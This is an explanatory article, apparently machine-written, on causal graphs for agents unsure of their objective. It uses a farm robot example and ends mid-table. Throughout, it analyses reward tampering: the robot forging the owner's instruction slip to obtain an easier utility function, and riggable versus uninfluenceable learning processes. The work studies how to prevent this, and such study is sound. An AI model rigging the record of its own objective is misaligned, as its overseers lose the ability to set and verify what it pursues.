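# Causal graphs for agents with uncertain objectives: noise, records and interventions on utility

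## What are noise variables, interventions and counterfactuals?

A causal model is a mathematical description of how the parts of a system affect one another. Economists, epidemiologists and philosophers use such models to predict what will happen if someone changes one part, and to reason about what would have happened if someone had changed it earlier. More recently, researchers have applied them to agents, meaning anything that chooses actions in pursuit of an objective. Agents are particularly troublesome when they are told to maximise a utility function (a rule that gives every outcome a number) but don't yet know which function. Something in the world, here called the record, determines which function it is. The record may be a written instruction, a person's answer or a stored score. An agent that can affect the record can try to change either the outcome or the function used to score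 it.

A farm with one field can illustrate noise variables, interventions and counterfactuals. At noon the owner will write "wheat" or "barley" on a slip of paper, and a robot must plant the field. A field of wheat is worth 10 if the word on the slip is "wheat", a field of barley is worth 4 if the word is "barley", and a mismatch is worth nothing. If the robot doesn't interfere, the owner writes "wheat" with probability 0.3. The robot can wait and read the noon slip, which reduces the payoff by 0.5, or forge it, which reduces the payoff by 1. There is also an old slip in the drawer with "wheat" on it. The probability of 0.3 already accounts for any bearing the old slip has on the noon slip, but the old slip is the only instruction that exists when the robot makes its plan.

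### The farm as a set of equations

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) takes its definition of a structural causal model from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The model has four parts: exogenous variables (the noise), whose values come from outside the model; endogenous variables, whose values the model computes; a function for each endogenous variable; and a probability distribution over the noise. Each function computes its variable from that variable's parents (the endogenous variables with an arrow into it) and from a noise variable that belongs to it alone. No chain of arrows may lead back to its starting point. Only the noise is random, so the noise values determine the values of all the endogenous variables.

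On the farm, let A be the robot's whole plan for the day, R the noon slip, S the outcome (what grows in the field and what the plan cost) and U the score. Write u_r for the utility function that goes with the word r. The equations are:

```
R = the forged word    if the robot forges
    E_R                if it does not

S = (crop, cost)       crop = R if the robot waits and reads,
                       otherwise the crop its plan names

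U = u_R(S)             the worth of the crop under R, minus the cost
```

E_R is the noise behind the slip, which stands for whatever inclines the owner to one word or the other that day. It takes the value wheat with probability 0.3 and barley with probability 0.7. The field could also have noise, such as E_S for a bad batch of seed, and so could the score. The example holds both of these noise terms constant, so they can be left out.

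The probability of any event is the sum of the probabilities of the noise values that lead to it.

| Plan | U if E_R = wheat (0.3) | U if E_R = barley (0.7) | Expected U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant wheat at once | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Plant barley at once | 0 | 4 | 2.8 |
| Wait, then plant what the slip names | 9.5 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| Forge "wheat", plant wheat | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Forge "barley", plant barley | 3 | 3 | 3 |

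Forging wheat scores highest because this U depends on which slip is on the table at the end. That ranking doesn't settle whether anyone should grade a robot this way.

An equation in a causal model is an assignment, with the effect on the left. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, illustrates this with the equation y = βx + u, which the geneticist Sewall Wright used in the 1920s. Here x is the severity of a disease, y is the severity of a symptom, and u is everything else that affects the symptom. The equation can be rearranged as x = (y − u)/β, which a careless reader might take to mean that the symptom causes the disease. Wright added arrows to rule that out. On the farm, likewise, anyone can deduce from a score of 10 that the slip has wheat on it, but this deduction goes from effect to cause, against the direction of the arrows.

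As Pearl points out, leaving an arrow out of such a drawing is a stronger assumption than putting one in. An arrow from A to R means only that the plan may affect the slip, while omitting it means that the plan has no influence on the slip. The farm model has no arrow from S to R, so it assumes that the owner does not look at the field and write down what is already growing there.

Pearl treats noise as part of physical reality, consisting of factors that affect the system but are not in the equations. This makes it different from measurement error or the residuals from fitting a line to data. Everitt and colleagues require the noise variables to be independent of one another, whereas Pearl lets them correlate and marks the connection with a dashed double-headed arrow. If a weather forecast swayed the owner and the same weather then determined the yield, E_R and E_S would be correlated, and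 a modeller would have to draw that arrow or add the weather as a variable.

### Why the robot's plan has no equation

The list above has no line for A. If it included A = "plant barley at once", the model would describe one particular robot whose action was already fixed.

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph in which some nodes are marked as decisions or utilities. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) draw decisions as rectangles, utilities as octagons, and everything else as circles or rounded boxes. Arrows into a decision are dotted. They are called information links, and they show what the agent knows when it chooses. The diagram leaves open how this information affects the decision until the agent settles on a way of choosing, so a robot that sees the slip may still plant what it likes.

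The farm has no information link if A is a whole plan made in the morning, because the robot knows nothing about the noon slip when it picks the plan. We could instead split the day into a morning decision (wait, forge or plant) and a planting decision at noon, with a dotted arrow from R to the second. When the two are combined into one plan, the equation for S captures this dependence on R by setting a waiting robot's crop equal to R. The single plan is easier to handle, and Everitt and colleagues also consider only one decision, noting that earlier work reduces several decisions to one by assigning policies to the later ones.

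The diagram alone contains no numbers. Adding a function for every node except the decisions, and a distribution over the noise, turns it into a structural causal influence model, an idea that Everitt and colleagues credit to the statistician Philip Dawid. A policy supplies the missing function, which maps what the agent observes to a decision and has its own noise variable so that the agent can randomise. Adding a policy turns the influence model into an ordinary structural causal model, in which expected utility is a definite number. An optimal policy makes that number as large as possible. Each row of the table corresponds to one policy.

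Leaving the decision without a function also lets a modeller add or remove an information link without changing any of the model's functions. For example, a robot that cannot forge earns 3 from its best plan if it doesn't look at the slip. If it can look without giving anything up, it earns 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8, so looking is worth 2.8, well above the 0.5 it would normally give up to look. For a robot that can forge, looking is worth nothing, because it can earn 9 without looking.

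### Reading the slip and setting the slip

Suppose the word on the slip is wheat. What follows from that depends on how the word got there.

If the robot reads the slip without having changed it, the word on it is evidence of the owner's inclination. Because R = E_R, reading "wheat" raises the probability that the owner was inclined to wheat from 0.3 to 1. This is ordinary conditioning, and it could be done from a table of past slips and inclinations without a causal model.

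Suppose an outside intervention sets the slip to wheat, written do(R = wheat). To model this, we replace the equation for R with R = wheat and leave the other equations unchanged. This removes the arrows into R and keeps the arrows out of it. The owner's inclination keeps its old probability of 0.3, because an imposed word gives no evidence about the owner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill, where the knob sets the gas level, the gas level and the igniter set the flame, and the flame cooks the meat. Suppose the knob is on high and someone sets the flame to low by other means (kerosene and a match, in the entry's example). The meat comes out rare, but the gas level stays high because the intervention affects only the flame and the variables downstream of it.

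Observing a variable and setting it sometimes give the same answer. Pearl shows for a simple chain that they agree about a later variable when it depends only on the one observed or set, plus independent noise. The same is true of the score here. If wheat is in the ground and the plan cost nothing, U is 10 whether the owner wrote the word on the slip or somebody imposed it. The two cases differ only upstream, in what we can infer about the owner. An imposed word doesn't reveal the owner's wishes, and a grader who looks only at U can't tell that it was imposed.

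Forging is similar to do(R = wheat), but it works differently. The modeller applies the do-operator, which replaces the equation for R and carries no penalty. A robot that forges acts through A and incurs a penalty of 1, and the unchanged equation for R then produces a slip marked "wheat".

There is a gentler kind of intervention as well. A soft intervention puts a different function in place of the old one, where do() puts a constant. Say the owner locks the slip in a box. Then R = E_R whatever the robot tries; the owner's inclination still decides the word, and only the arrow from A has gone. (Replacing the function behind a node becomes a subject of its own once people start editing an agent's utility function.)

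R_a is the word on the slip under the intervention do(A = a). Everitt and colleagues call it a potential response. Its value is fixed once the noise is fixed. If E_R = barley, then R_a is barley when the plan a is to wait and wheat when the plan is to forge wheat.

### What the owner would have written

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) follows Pearl in ranking causal questions on three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Each level needs stronger assumptions than the one below it. A counterfactual question is about what would have happened had something been different, given what somebody actually observed. The paper describes this as conditioning first and then intervening.

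An example: the robot planted wheat at once and scored 0. What would it have scored if it had waited?

1. Infer the noise. A score of 0 with wheat in the ground means that the slip has barley on it. Nobody forged the slip, so E_R = barley, with certainty.
2. Change the action. Replace the robot's plan by "wait and read", and touch nothing else.
3. Recompute. With E_R = barley the slip has barley on it, the robot plants barley, and U = 4 − 0.5 = 3.5.

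The table's figure of 5.3 for waiting is also right, but it is what waiting earns on average before anybody knows anything. After a failed wheat crop the owner's inclination is no longer in doubt, and the figure for waiting on this particular day is 3.5.

The steps only work in this order. "Planted at once" and "waited" contradict each other, so no single set of equations can include both. The first step stores the evidence in the noise, so the old plan can then be dropped. Pearl does the same with Wright's formula. If we observe x0 and y0, the noise must be y0 − βx0, so if x had been x1 instead, y would have been y0 + β(x1 − x0).

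In the second step, changing the robot's action must not change the action's causes. If we suppose that the robot had waited, we don't also suppose that somebody had told it to wait or that the owner was in a different mood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares structural counterfactuals to what the philosopher David Lewis called non-backtracking ones, in which the new action occurs as if by a small miracle and its causes stay as they were.

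Sometimes the first step provides no information. Suppose the robot forges "wheat" on the slip and plants wheat, and we ask what the owner would have written if left alone. Under the robot's plan, the slip would have "wheat" on it for either value of E_R, so seeing it leaves the probabilities at 0.3 and 0.7. The answer is therefore "wheat, with probability 0.3".

Equations are needed, even though probabilities are easier to obtain, because probabilities alone can leave a counterfactual question open. *Counterfactual Probabilities* (Balke and Pearl, 2013), which dates from 1994, illustrates this with a party. When Ann goes, Bob goes nine times in ten, and when she stays away, he stays away nine times in ten. Tonight both are absent. Would Bob have come if Ann had? If he misses her parties only because he sometimes falls ill or has a paper to finish, the answer is 90 per cent. But perhaps he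 misses them only when he is angry with her, and on those days he does the opposite of whatever she does. Then the answer is 100 per cent, since an angry Bob would have turned up tonight. The two explanations give the same probabilities but differ in the function that links Ann, Bob and the noise, so a model without that function doesn't determine a single answer. Whether data could ever supply the function is a harder question.

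Balke and Pearl also show that when the cause and effect are both yes-or-no, the noise can be reduced to a choice among four functions, however complicated its origins, because only four functions from one to the other are possible. If we compare two of the robot's plans, leaving the slip alone and forging "wheat", the farm example uses two of the four. On some days the slip has wheat on it either way, and on the others it has barley unless the robot forges. The equation for R gives probability zero to the counterpart of angry Bob, a slip that would have wheat on it if left alone but barley if the robot tried to forge wheat.

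Counterfactuals can also be nested, so that a value from one hypothetical world is used in another. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a system shows posts to a user, the posts shift the user's opinions, and posts and opinions together determine the clicks. A nested counterfactual is how often the user would click on the usual posts if they held the opinions that some other posts would have produced. On the farm, nesting lets us score the field from one hypothetical world by the slip from another. Let a be the plan of forging the slip and planting wheat, and let a0 be a default policy, a fixed behaviour such as doing nothing. Then u_{R_{a0}}(S_a) scores the forger's field by the slip the owner would have written without interference. When E_R = barley, this score is 0 − 1 = −1, whereas the forged slip gives 9.

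Dawid objected to such mixtures in 2000. Nobody can observe the same noon both with a forger and without one, so he opposed treating the two outcomes as if they had a joint probability. Pearl replies that each half of the statement has its own modified set of equations and that one value of the noise can satisfy both. On the farm, "The slip would have wheat on it if the robot forged, and barley if it did not" is the event E_R = barley, which has probability 0.7. This answers the charge that such statements are meaningless, but only if one accepts the equations, which a sceptic doubts. A decision-theoretic school of causal inference avoids the argument by working entirely with observable quantities, according to *Causal Inference* (2025), a review of the competing frameworks. Someone who stays within those limits cannot write down R_{a0} for a day on which the robot forged.

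### Two copies of the graph, one set of noise

A twin network shows the three steps in a single diagram. It contains two copies of the graph, one for what happened and one for the hypothetical, and both copies share the same noise variables. Stars mark the hypothetical copy.

```
   actual copy      shared noise      hypothetical copy

        A                                    A*
       / \                                  /  \
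      v   v                                v    v
      S<--R <----------- E_R ------------> R*-->S*
       \ /                                  \  /
        v                                    vv
        U                                    U*
```

Evidence goes on the left and the changed action on the right. For the failed wheat crop, we set A to "plant wheat at once" and U to 0 on the left, set A* to "wait" on the right, and compute U*. The two sides are connected only through E_R, and the evidence leaves barley as its only possible value, so U* is 3.5 as before. If E_R were drawn separately for each side, the evidence would not affect U*, which would return to the average of 5.3. Balke and Pearl give the noise the same value in both worlds, and the rest of the method depends on this.

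Keeping observations and interventions on separate copies of the graph turns a counterfactual into a routine calculation. *Approximating Counterfactual Bounds while Fusing Observational, Biased and Randomised Data Sources* (2023) treats a counterfactual as analogous to an interventional query on the bigger graph. It also mentions structures with more than two copies, which would be useful for comparing several of the robot's plans on the same day. A farm model with one noise variable gains nothing from this method, but in a large model, inferring the noise can be the computationally demanding part, as *Estimating Categorical Counterfactuals via Deep Twin Networks* (2021) observes. Observations tend to make initially independent noise variables dependent, so the modeller has to store a joint distribution over all of them. *"What if?" in Probabilistic Logic Programming* (2023) explains that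 the twin method is used to avoid storing this distribution.

The ban on loops matters here too. *Efficient Counterfactual Reasoning in ProbLog via Single World Intervention Programs* (2026), which examines twin networks in ProbLog, a programming language that combines logic with probabilities, requires that the program have a unique solution in a certain technical sense. The absence of loops is enough to guarantee this. With a loop, the equations can have more than one solution. If the owner wrote down whatever the robot planted, and the robot planted whatever the owner wrote, the equations would hold whether both were wheat or both were barley, and no value of the noise would determine which.

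### Exogenous to whom?

Which variables count as noise is the modeler's choice, not a fact about nature. Pearl describes exogenous factors as ones that "the modeler decides to keep unexplained", and that decision depends on who is acting. *Subjective Causality* (Halpern and Piermont, 2024) uses interest rates as an example. They are endogenous to the Federal Reserve, which is deciding whether to change them, but a company that wants to borrow at the going rate may as well treat them as exogenous.

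The slip works the same way. If the robot cannot get near it, R = E_R. A modeller could then drop the equation and treat the slip as the noise. A plan can depend on an exogenous variable even though no action can set one, so that robot can still wait and plant accordingly, just as Halpern and Piermont's company can resolve to borrow if the rate is 5 per cent. If the robot has access to the desk, A must be a parent of R, and R must be endogenous.

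Wrongly modelling a variable as exogenous does more harm than wrongly modelling it as endogenous. Suppose a designer models the slip as exogenous when the robot can in fact alter it. In the model, the best plan is to wait, which yields 5.3, so the designer expects the robot to wait. The actual robot, if it maximises U over everything it can do, forges the slip and gets 9. The opposite mistake does little harm, because an endogenous R with no influence from A gives the same numbers as an exogenous one and also lets us ask about do(R).

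The model can also include earlier causes. If the owner writes wheat only three times in ten largely because of the price of grain, the price can become a variable with its own equation and noise, and the model then computes the 0.3 instead of taking it as given. This makes little difference for a robot that only plants, but a robot that also trades grain could change the word on the slip by shifting the price, without going near the desk.

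## How does a causal graph show that an agent does not know its objective?

An agent can maximise expected utility only if its model assigns a number to every plan. The farm robot has such a model because it knows the equations, the probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, and what each crop is worth under each word. It lacks only the word itself, so not knowing its objective amounts to not knowing the value of one variable. A causal graph can represent this in the same way as ignorance of the weather, with a node that has a probability distribution and no information link to the decision.

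The economist John Harsanyi took this approach to games in a three-part paper from 1967 and 1968. Players often don't know one another's payoffs, but the theory requires the payoffs to be specified. Harsanyi added an opening move in which nature draws the payoffs from a distribution known to everyone and shows each player only part of the result. The players then know all the rules of the enlarged game, but not the full result of nature's move. In the usual application, players see their own payoffs and have to guess other people's, whereas the robot doesn't see its own.

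These graphs come from decision analysis. In a paper published in 1984, Ronald Howard and James Matheson put decisions, uncertain quantities and payoffs into a single graph, the influence diagram. The causal version added the requirement that arrows have a causal meaning. *Understanding Agent Incentives*, by Everitt and colleagues, gives a general method for cases where nobody knows how a variable depends on its parents. The modeller adds another parent, Θ, whose value selects the relationship, and draws no arrow from Θ to any decision. The modeller must also choose a prior probability distribution for Θ and spell out the relationship for every value it can take, so the agent cannot learn of an objective that the model omits. For example, a robot whose model contains only wheat and barley cannot learn that the owner wants rye.

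### Where the doubt can sit

An agent's uncertainty about its objective can appear in four places in the graph. The graphs below show a robot that plants at once. If the robot can wait and read first, the graph also has an arrow from R to S.

```
hidden parameter           A --> S --> U <-- Θ

noise in the score         A --> S --> U          (E_U, usually not drawn)

record not yet read        A --> S --> U <-- R

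record not yet written     A --> S --> U <-- R
                           |                 ^
                           +-----------------+
```

Suppose the owner writes nothing down and judges the field in autumn by a private wish. That wish is a hidden parameter Θ, and U = u_Θ(S). Θ is hidden only in the sense that no arrow runs directly from it to a decision. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) represent an unknown reward function this way in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. When the agent acts over several rounds, they let each action depend on earlier states, actions and rewards, because these carry information about Θ. For example, if wheat scores 0 in the first year, the agent has good reason to plant barley in the second.

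The owner may instead have no settled wish and score the field on a whim, favouring wheat three days in ten. A structural causal influence model already gives every variable, including utility, its own noise, so E_U can represent the whim without an extra node. The expected scores are the same as before. But E_U belongs to U alone and is independent of all other noise, so nothing the robot could observe in the morning would help it predict the whim. If the owner's mood might also show in a remark at breakfast, the modeller has to make the mood a node with arrows to both the remark and the score.

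The structural causal decision models in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) make this easier to see because they list each noise variable separately and include it in the graph, with its arrows. The definition allows one noise variable to point at two others, so a mood that affects both the remark and the score appears in the graph with an arrow to each.

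Now suppose the owner wrote the slip last night and sealed it in an envelope. This graph is identical to the one with a hidden parameter, except that the node is labelled R instead of Θ. The two differ in practice because someone can open the envelope, which the modeller represents by adding a dotted arrow from R to A. The same arrow from Θ would mean that the robot could observe the owner's mind directly.

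If the owner won't write the slip until noon and the robot has free access to the desk, the robot's action can affect the slip, so the graph has an arrow from A to R. Adding an arrow from R back to A would create a loop. For this reason, Everitt and colleagues, in *Agent Incentives*, define the value of information only for variables that the decision cannot affect. The noon slip can inform only a separate planting decision at noon. Benthall and Lujan's models specify which actions are allowed at each decision given the values of its parents, so they can rule out a second planting at noon if the robot already planted the field in the morning.

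The time at which the owner writes matters only if it gives the robot a chance to influence what is written. If the robot cannot get near the desk, a slip written at noon has the same graph as one sealed the night before. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) compares two instructions about an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward function that somebody wrote in the envelope an hour ago cannot change it, whereas an agent told to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour can write the contents itself. The blog post *Reward function learning* makes the same distinction between looking up what is right on a "read-only list" and learning it by a process that the agent can influence.

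### What reading the slip is worth

A robot that can neither touch the slip nor read it before planting chooses wheat. An observer could not distinguish it from a robot with a single, known utility function in which a wheat field is worth 3 and a barley field 2.8. If a robot cannot influence the slip, uncertainty about the objective changes its behaviour only if information can arrive before it acts.

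If the agent waits, it gets that information and its expected utility is 5.8 − 0.5 = 5.3, which is 2.3 more than the best plan without the information. This comparison goes back to Howard's 1966 work on the value of information, where the value is the best expected utility with an information link minus the best without it. Leaving out the 0.5 lost to the delay, the difference is the 2.8 found earlier.

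Let p be the probability that the owner writes "wheat". Before subtracting the loss from the delay, a robot that reads earns 10p + 4(1 − p) on average. A robot that doesn't read must pick one crop, so it earns at most the larger of those two terms. The gain from reading is therefore the smaller term, which comes from the days when the robot would otherwise have planted the wrong crop. At p = 0.3 the gain is 2.8, close to its maximum of about 2.86 at p = 2/7, where the two crops tie. At p = 0.9 the gain is only 0.4, less than the loss from the delay, so the robot should plant wheat without waiting. Waiting is worthwhile when p is between 0.05 and 0.875.

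Benthall and Lujan distinguish the best decision rule, which can use only what the agent observes, from the action an omniscient agent would take. They point out that there may be no rule that always matches the omniscient agent's choice. In the farm example, no rule does so in the morning, because every crop is wrong on some days.

The graph alone can show that an observation is useless, but showing that one is useful also requires numbers. According to the criterion in *Agent Incentives*, an observation can help only if some path connects it to a utility that the decision affects and the agent's other observations don't block that path. Suppose again that the price of grain influences the owner. A robot that can't see the slip would benefit from knowing the price. Once the robot has read the slip, the price is useless because it affects the score only through the word on the slip. Everitt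 and colleagues give a similar example of a program that recommends how much a person should eat. The person's step count helps the program, but an estimate of walking distance calculated from that count adds nothing.

An open path does not guarantee that the observation is valuable, though. Suppose an owner who wrote "barley" would still give 5 for a field of wheat and only 4 for barley, so that wheat is the better crop whichever word is on the slip. The arrow from R to U is still there and the robot still doesn't know its utility function, but reading the slip would not change what it plants. Everitt and colleagues prove that every graph that passes their test has some set of numbers for which the observation is valuable, but it takes arithmetic to find out whether a particular farm has such numbers.

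### Barley in other units

If we multiply every utility under the "barley" slip by 10, a field of barley under that slip is worth 40. A robot that has read "barley" behaves exactly as before, because multiplying a utility function by a positive number leaves its ranking of plans unchanged. A robot that hasn't read the slip now expects 3 from wheat and 28 from barley, so it switches to barley. Any factor above 3/2.8, or about 1.07, reverses the choice.

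The multiplication can also stop the robot from reading. In the farm's equations, the cost of a plan is part of u_r(S), so the multiplication raises the cost of waiting from 0.5 to 5 on barley days. Waiting then earns 0.3 × 9.5 + 0.7 × 35 = 27.35, slightly less than the 28 from planting barley at once. If the modeller had kept the cost outside the two utility functions, at 0.5 regardless of the slip, waiting would earn 30.5 and the robot would still read.

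The graph shows none of this, because the scales are inside the function for U. Anyone who writes U = u_R(S) has compared a unit of u_wheat with a unit of u_barley, whether they meant to or not. In a small simulated world built by Armstrong and colleagues, an agent can collect money, worth 10 if its proper career is banking, or a stethoscope, worth 1 if its proper career is medicine. It can ask either of two parents which career is right. Until it asks, it uses an equal mixture of the two functions, under which the money is worth 5 and the stethoscope 0.5, so it strongly favours the money. Armstrong and colleagues chose 10 and 1 to represent a career in which reward comes more easily. A designer who had measured the two careers in different units could have produced the same figures, and the agent would behave in the same way.

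The farm's 10 and 4 can be averaged if both are in hundreds of pounds, because they share a unit. It's much less clear what would justify averaging them if they are separate ratings of how pleased the owner would be in two different frames of mind. One fix is to rescale each function so that its worst crop gets 0 and its best gets 1, but that is itself a decision about how much each possible goal should count. On the farm, it makes wheat worth 0.3 and barley 0.7 to a robot that can't read, which reverses the original choice. It also loses the information that success with wheat is worth two and a half times as much as success with barley.

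Adding a constant is less harmful. If every outcome under "barley" gains 100 points, every plan gains 70 on average and the choice stays the same. This holds only if the plan doesn't affect the slip. If the robot could forge the slip, the extra 100 points would give it more incentive to make the slip say "barley".

### Which utility function counts

When the robot can't affect the slip, there is no ambiguity about which word should score the field. When it can, someone has to specify which version of the record they mean. With R_a and the default policy a0 as before, write S_a for the outcome of plan a and r0 for the record in force when the robot chooses. The four objectives are:

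| Objective | What the agent maximises | What stays the same from plan to plan |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | E[u_{R_a}(S_a)] | Only the noise; the record and the outcome both follow the plan |
| Counterfactual | E[u_{R_{a0}}(S_a)] | The record as the default policy would have left it |
| Current-record | E[u_{r0}(S_a)] | The record in force at the moment of choice |
| Hidden-goal | E[u_Θ(S_a)] | The goal, whatever the record contains |

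All four grade the real field, S_a. They differ only in the subscript on u.

A quantity can be the same under every plan and still be unknown to the robot. Under the counterfactual objective, the noise determines R_{a0} and no plan can change it, but in the morning the robot still gives it a 0.3 chance of being wheat. The current-record objective removes this uncertainty because the old slip in the drawer makes r0 wheat, so planting wheat at once is worth 10. The formula for the hidden-goal objective does not include the record. The record can still affect S_a, because a robot that reads the slip may plant differently. To judge how far to trust the slip, the robot needs probabilities that connect the slip to Θ.

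The ordinary and counterfactual objectives give the same score to a plan that leaves the slip alone, provided that the default policy leaves it alone too. But a robot that forges "wheat" and plants wheat scores 9 on the ordinary objective and averages 2 on the counterfactual one.

Everitt and colleagues analyse a version of each objective in their work on reward tampering, where the reward function may change at every time step. They describe the current-record objective as a small change to the sum of rewards. The agent scores each future state by the reward function in force now, whereas the ordinary objective uses the one in force when that state arrives. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the counterfactual objective with a third envelope. The agent is told to maximise the reward that somebody would have written in it if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still put its own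 message in the envelope, but this gives it no information about what would otherwise have been there.

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed an agent of this general kind as an alternative to reinforcement learning, in which an agent's goal is to maximise the reward it expects to receive. Since that goal differs from human goals, Dewey argued, very capable agents built on it would often work at cross-purposes to people. The alternative is a "value learner", which can learn and maximise any initially unknown utility function, provided that its designers specify what counts as evidence about that function. *Value learners and wireheading*, a forum discussion, explains the rule for choosing an action. The agent goes through every possible future history h of its actions and observations. It weights each one by the probability that the action leads there, and by the distribution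 over utility functions that would hold if that history came about:

Σ_h P(h | a) Σ_u P(u | h) u(h)

This formula is compatible with two of the four objectives, depending on how the designers define P(u | h). If P(u | h) assigns probability 1 to whichever function matches the slip at the end of h, forged or not, the agent has the ordinary objective. If it is a Bayesian belief about a fixed Θ given everything in h, including whether the robot forged the slip, the agent has the hidden-goal objective. Dewey leaves it to the designers to specify what counts as evidence, and their choice determines whether the robot gains by forging the slip.

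Armstrong and colleagues use a formula of the same form for the value of a policy, and they note that its inner sum gives one number for each history. The sum therefore defines a single, definite utility function over histories, and an agent that maximises that function behaves identically. This means one can describe the ordinary farm robot as unsure of its objective for the field, or as certain of its objective for the field and the slip together, and its actions are consistent with both descriptions. Armstrong and colleagues add that one can't tell from the single function whether the agent can steer the process by which it learns its goal. On the farm, the arrow from A to R represents this possibility, which is a good reason to keep the record as a separate node even though the robot's choices could be calculated without it.

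### Setting the score, the record or the function

"Intervening on the utility" can mean setting the number U, setting the record R, or replacing the function that computes U. The table gives the expected score of three plans under each operation, for a robot that can't forge and carries out its plan whatever happens.

| Operation | Plant wheat at once | Plant barley at once | Wait, then plant the word on the slip |
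|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2.8 | 5.3 |
| Set the number: do(U = 10) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Set the record: do(R = wheat) | 10 | 0 | 9.5 |
| Replace the function: use u_wheat whatever the slip | 10 | 0 | 2.5 |

Setting U to 10 is like writing 10 in the ledger. In the standard definition, utility nodes have no children, so U appears in no other variable's equation, and the field, the slip and the owner's inclination do not change. Neither does the robot's plan, if it has already chosen one. But if the robot knew about the 10 in advance, every plan would score the same and it would have no reason to prefer one.

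The record does have children. Setting the slip to wheat changes the function that scores the field. For a robot that waits, it also changes the crop, because the robot reads "wheat" and plants wheat. That robot scores 9.5 every time.

Replacing the function is a soft intervention on U. If the owner keeps writing slips as usual but the grader uses u_wheat regardless, the waiting robot still reads "barley" seven days in ten and plants barley, which now scores −0.5. Its average falls to 2.5. For the two plans that plant at once, this operation gives the same scores as setting the record, so comparing those scores couldn't distinguish the two operations. The replacement also gives the same scores as the current-record objective when the slip in the drawer has "wheat" on it. Other replacements, such as the earlier example of multiplying the barley utilities by 10, have no equivalent among the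 values of R.

By convention, utility nodes have no children, but Everitt and colleagues do not impose this rule in *Understanding Agent Incentives* because it makes some situations awkward to model. For example, an agent that acts repeatedly may see its earlier rewards before it acts again. Suppose the robot doesn't know what the owner privately wants. It plants wheat in the first year and sees its score before planting again in the second, so the graph has an arrow from the first year's U to the second year's decision. If somebody writes 10 in the ledger after the first harvest, a robot that doesn't know about the tampering will take the 10 as evidence that the owner wants wheat, and plant wheat again. A modeller who prefers to keep utility nodes childless can add a separate node for the displayed score and have U copy it. Changing the displayed score can then change the next year's crop,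 but setting U directly affects no other node.

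## When can the agent's actions change which utility function it ends up with?

An arrow from A to R shows that the robot can influence the slip, but it doesn't show whether the robot can use that influence to end up with a utility function that is easier to satisfy. A robot that can forge "wheat" on the slip clearly can. The answer is less clear for a robot that only chooses whom to ask, or whether to ask at all. Armstrong and colleagues developed a theory to distinguish such cases. They call a learning process unriggable if no plan can change its expected result, and uninfluenceable if its result depends only on facts about the environment, which no plan can change.

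### Where the utility function sits in the graph

The theory describes an agent that alternates between acting and observing a fixed number of times. Its history h lists everything it did and saw. An environment μ gives the probability of each observation after each action. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so it starts with a prior over possible environments. On the farm, if the robot can't forge anything, the environment is just the value of E_R. A learning process ρ gives, for every complete history, the probability ρ(u | h) that u is the utility function that counts.

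This definition is so broad that both reading the owner's slip and forging one count as learning processes. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a forum post that introduces the theory, suggests that it might make more sense to reserve the word "learning" for unriggable processes. The post keeps the wider usage because people call "ask your programmer" learning, and that process is riggable.

The two graphs below differ in where u gets its value. Here a is the agent's whole plan and U is its score.

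```
Learned from the history           Set by the environment

  a ---> h <--- μ                  a ---> h <--- μ
        / \                               |      |
       v   v                              v      v
   ρ-->u-->U                              U <--- u <--- η
```

In the left graph, the plan affects the history, which affects u. In the right graph, u depends on the environment μ through η(u | μ), the probability of each utility function in each environment. The plan still affects the history and the score, but no chain of arrows leads from the plan to u. Since the agent can't observe μ directly, it uses its history to update its beliefs about μ and then applies η.

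The right-hand graph is related to the earlier one with the hidden parameter Θ. Armstrong (2020), in *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms*, matches it to Everitt and colleagues' reward-tampering graphs, which have a node like Θ for the user's true reward function. He argues that this node is, to the agent, essentially one more part of an environment it can't see. Together, μ and η therefore play the same role as Θ and the rest of the environment.

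### The two conditions

A weighted average of utility functions, such as 0.3u_wheat + 0.7u_barley, is itself a utility function. Write ū(h) for the average that a complete history h leads to:

ū(h) = Σ_u ρ(u | h) u

The process is **unriggable** if, for every partial history k, the sum over complete histories

Σ_h P(h | k, a) ū(h)

is the same for every plan a. Otherwise it is riggable.

The process is **uninfluenceable** if there is a rule η, with only the environment as its input, such that for every u and h

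ρ(u | h) = Σ_μ η(u | μ) P(μ | h)

A robot that can forge the slip has a riggable process, because forging "wheat" changes the expected utility function from 0.3u_wheat + 0.7u_barley to u_wheat. If the robot has no access to the desk, its process is uninfluenceable, because η can assign u_wheat to the environment E_R = wheat and u_barley to the other.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. To prove this, take any partial history k and any plan a, and work out the probability that the agent ends up with u:

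```
Σ_h P(h | k, a) ρ(u | h)
    = Σ_h P(h | k, a) Σ_μ η(u | μ) P(μ | h)
    = Σ_μ η(u | μ) Σ_h P(h | k, a) P(μ | h)
    = Σ_μ η(u | μ) P(μ | k)
```

The first step substitutes the definition and the second changes the order of the sums. The third holds because averaging the agent's later beliefs about μ over everything it might do and see gives its present belief. The plan picks actions using only the history, so it carries no extra evidence about μ. The last line doesn't contain a, so every plan gives the same probability of ending up with u. Multiplying by u and adding over all the utility functions gives the condition for unriggability.

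### A child who asks a parent

Armstrong and colleagues' example of parents giving career advice in a small simulated world also has a one-step version, with no money or stethoscope to collect. A child asks either its mother or its father whether to become a banker or a doctor, and that parent's answer determines the child's career. The banker's function u_B is worth 10 and the doctor's function u_D is worth 1, whichever parent the child asks. There are four environments. In μ_BD, for example, the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor".

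The learning process is the same in every row of this table. Only the child's prior changes.

| The child's prior | Expected function if it asks the mother | Expected function if it asks the father | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ_BB and μ_DD, 1/2 each | ½u_B + ½u_D | ½u_B + ½u_D | uninfluenceable |
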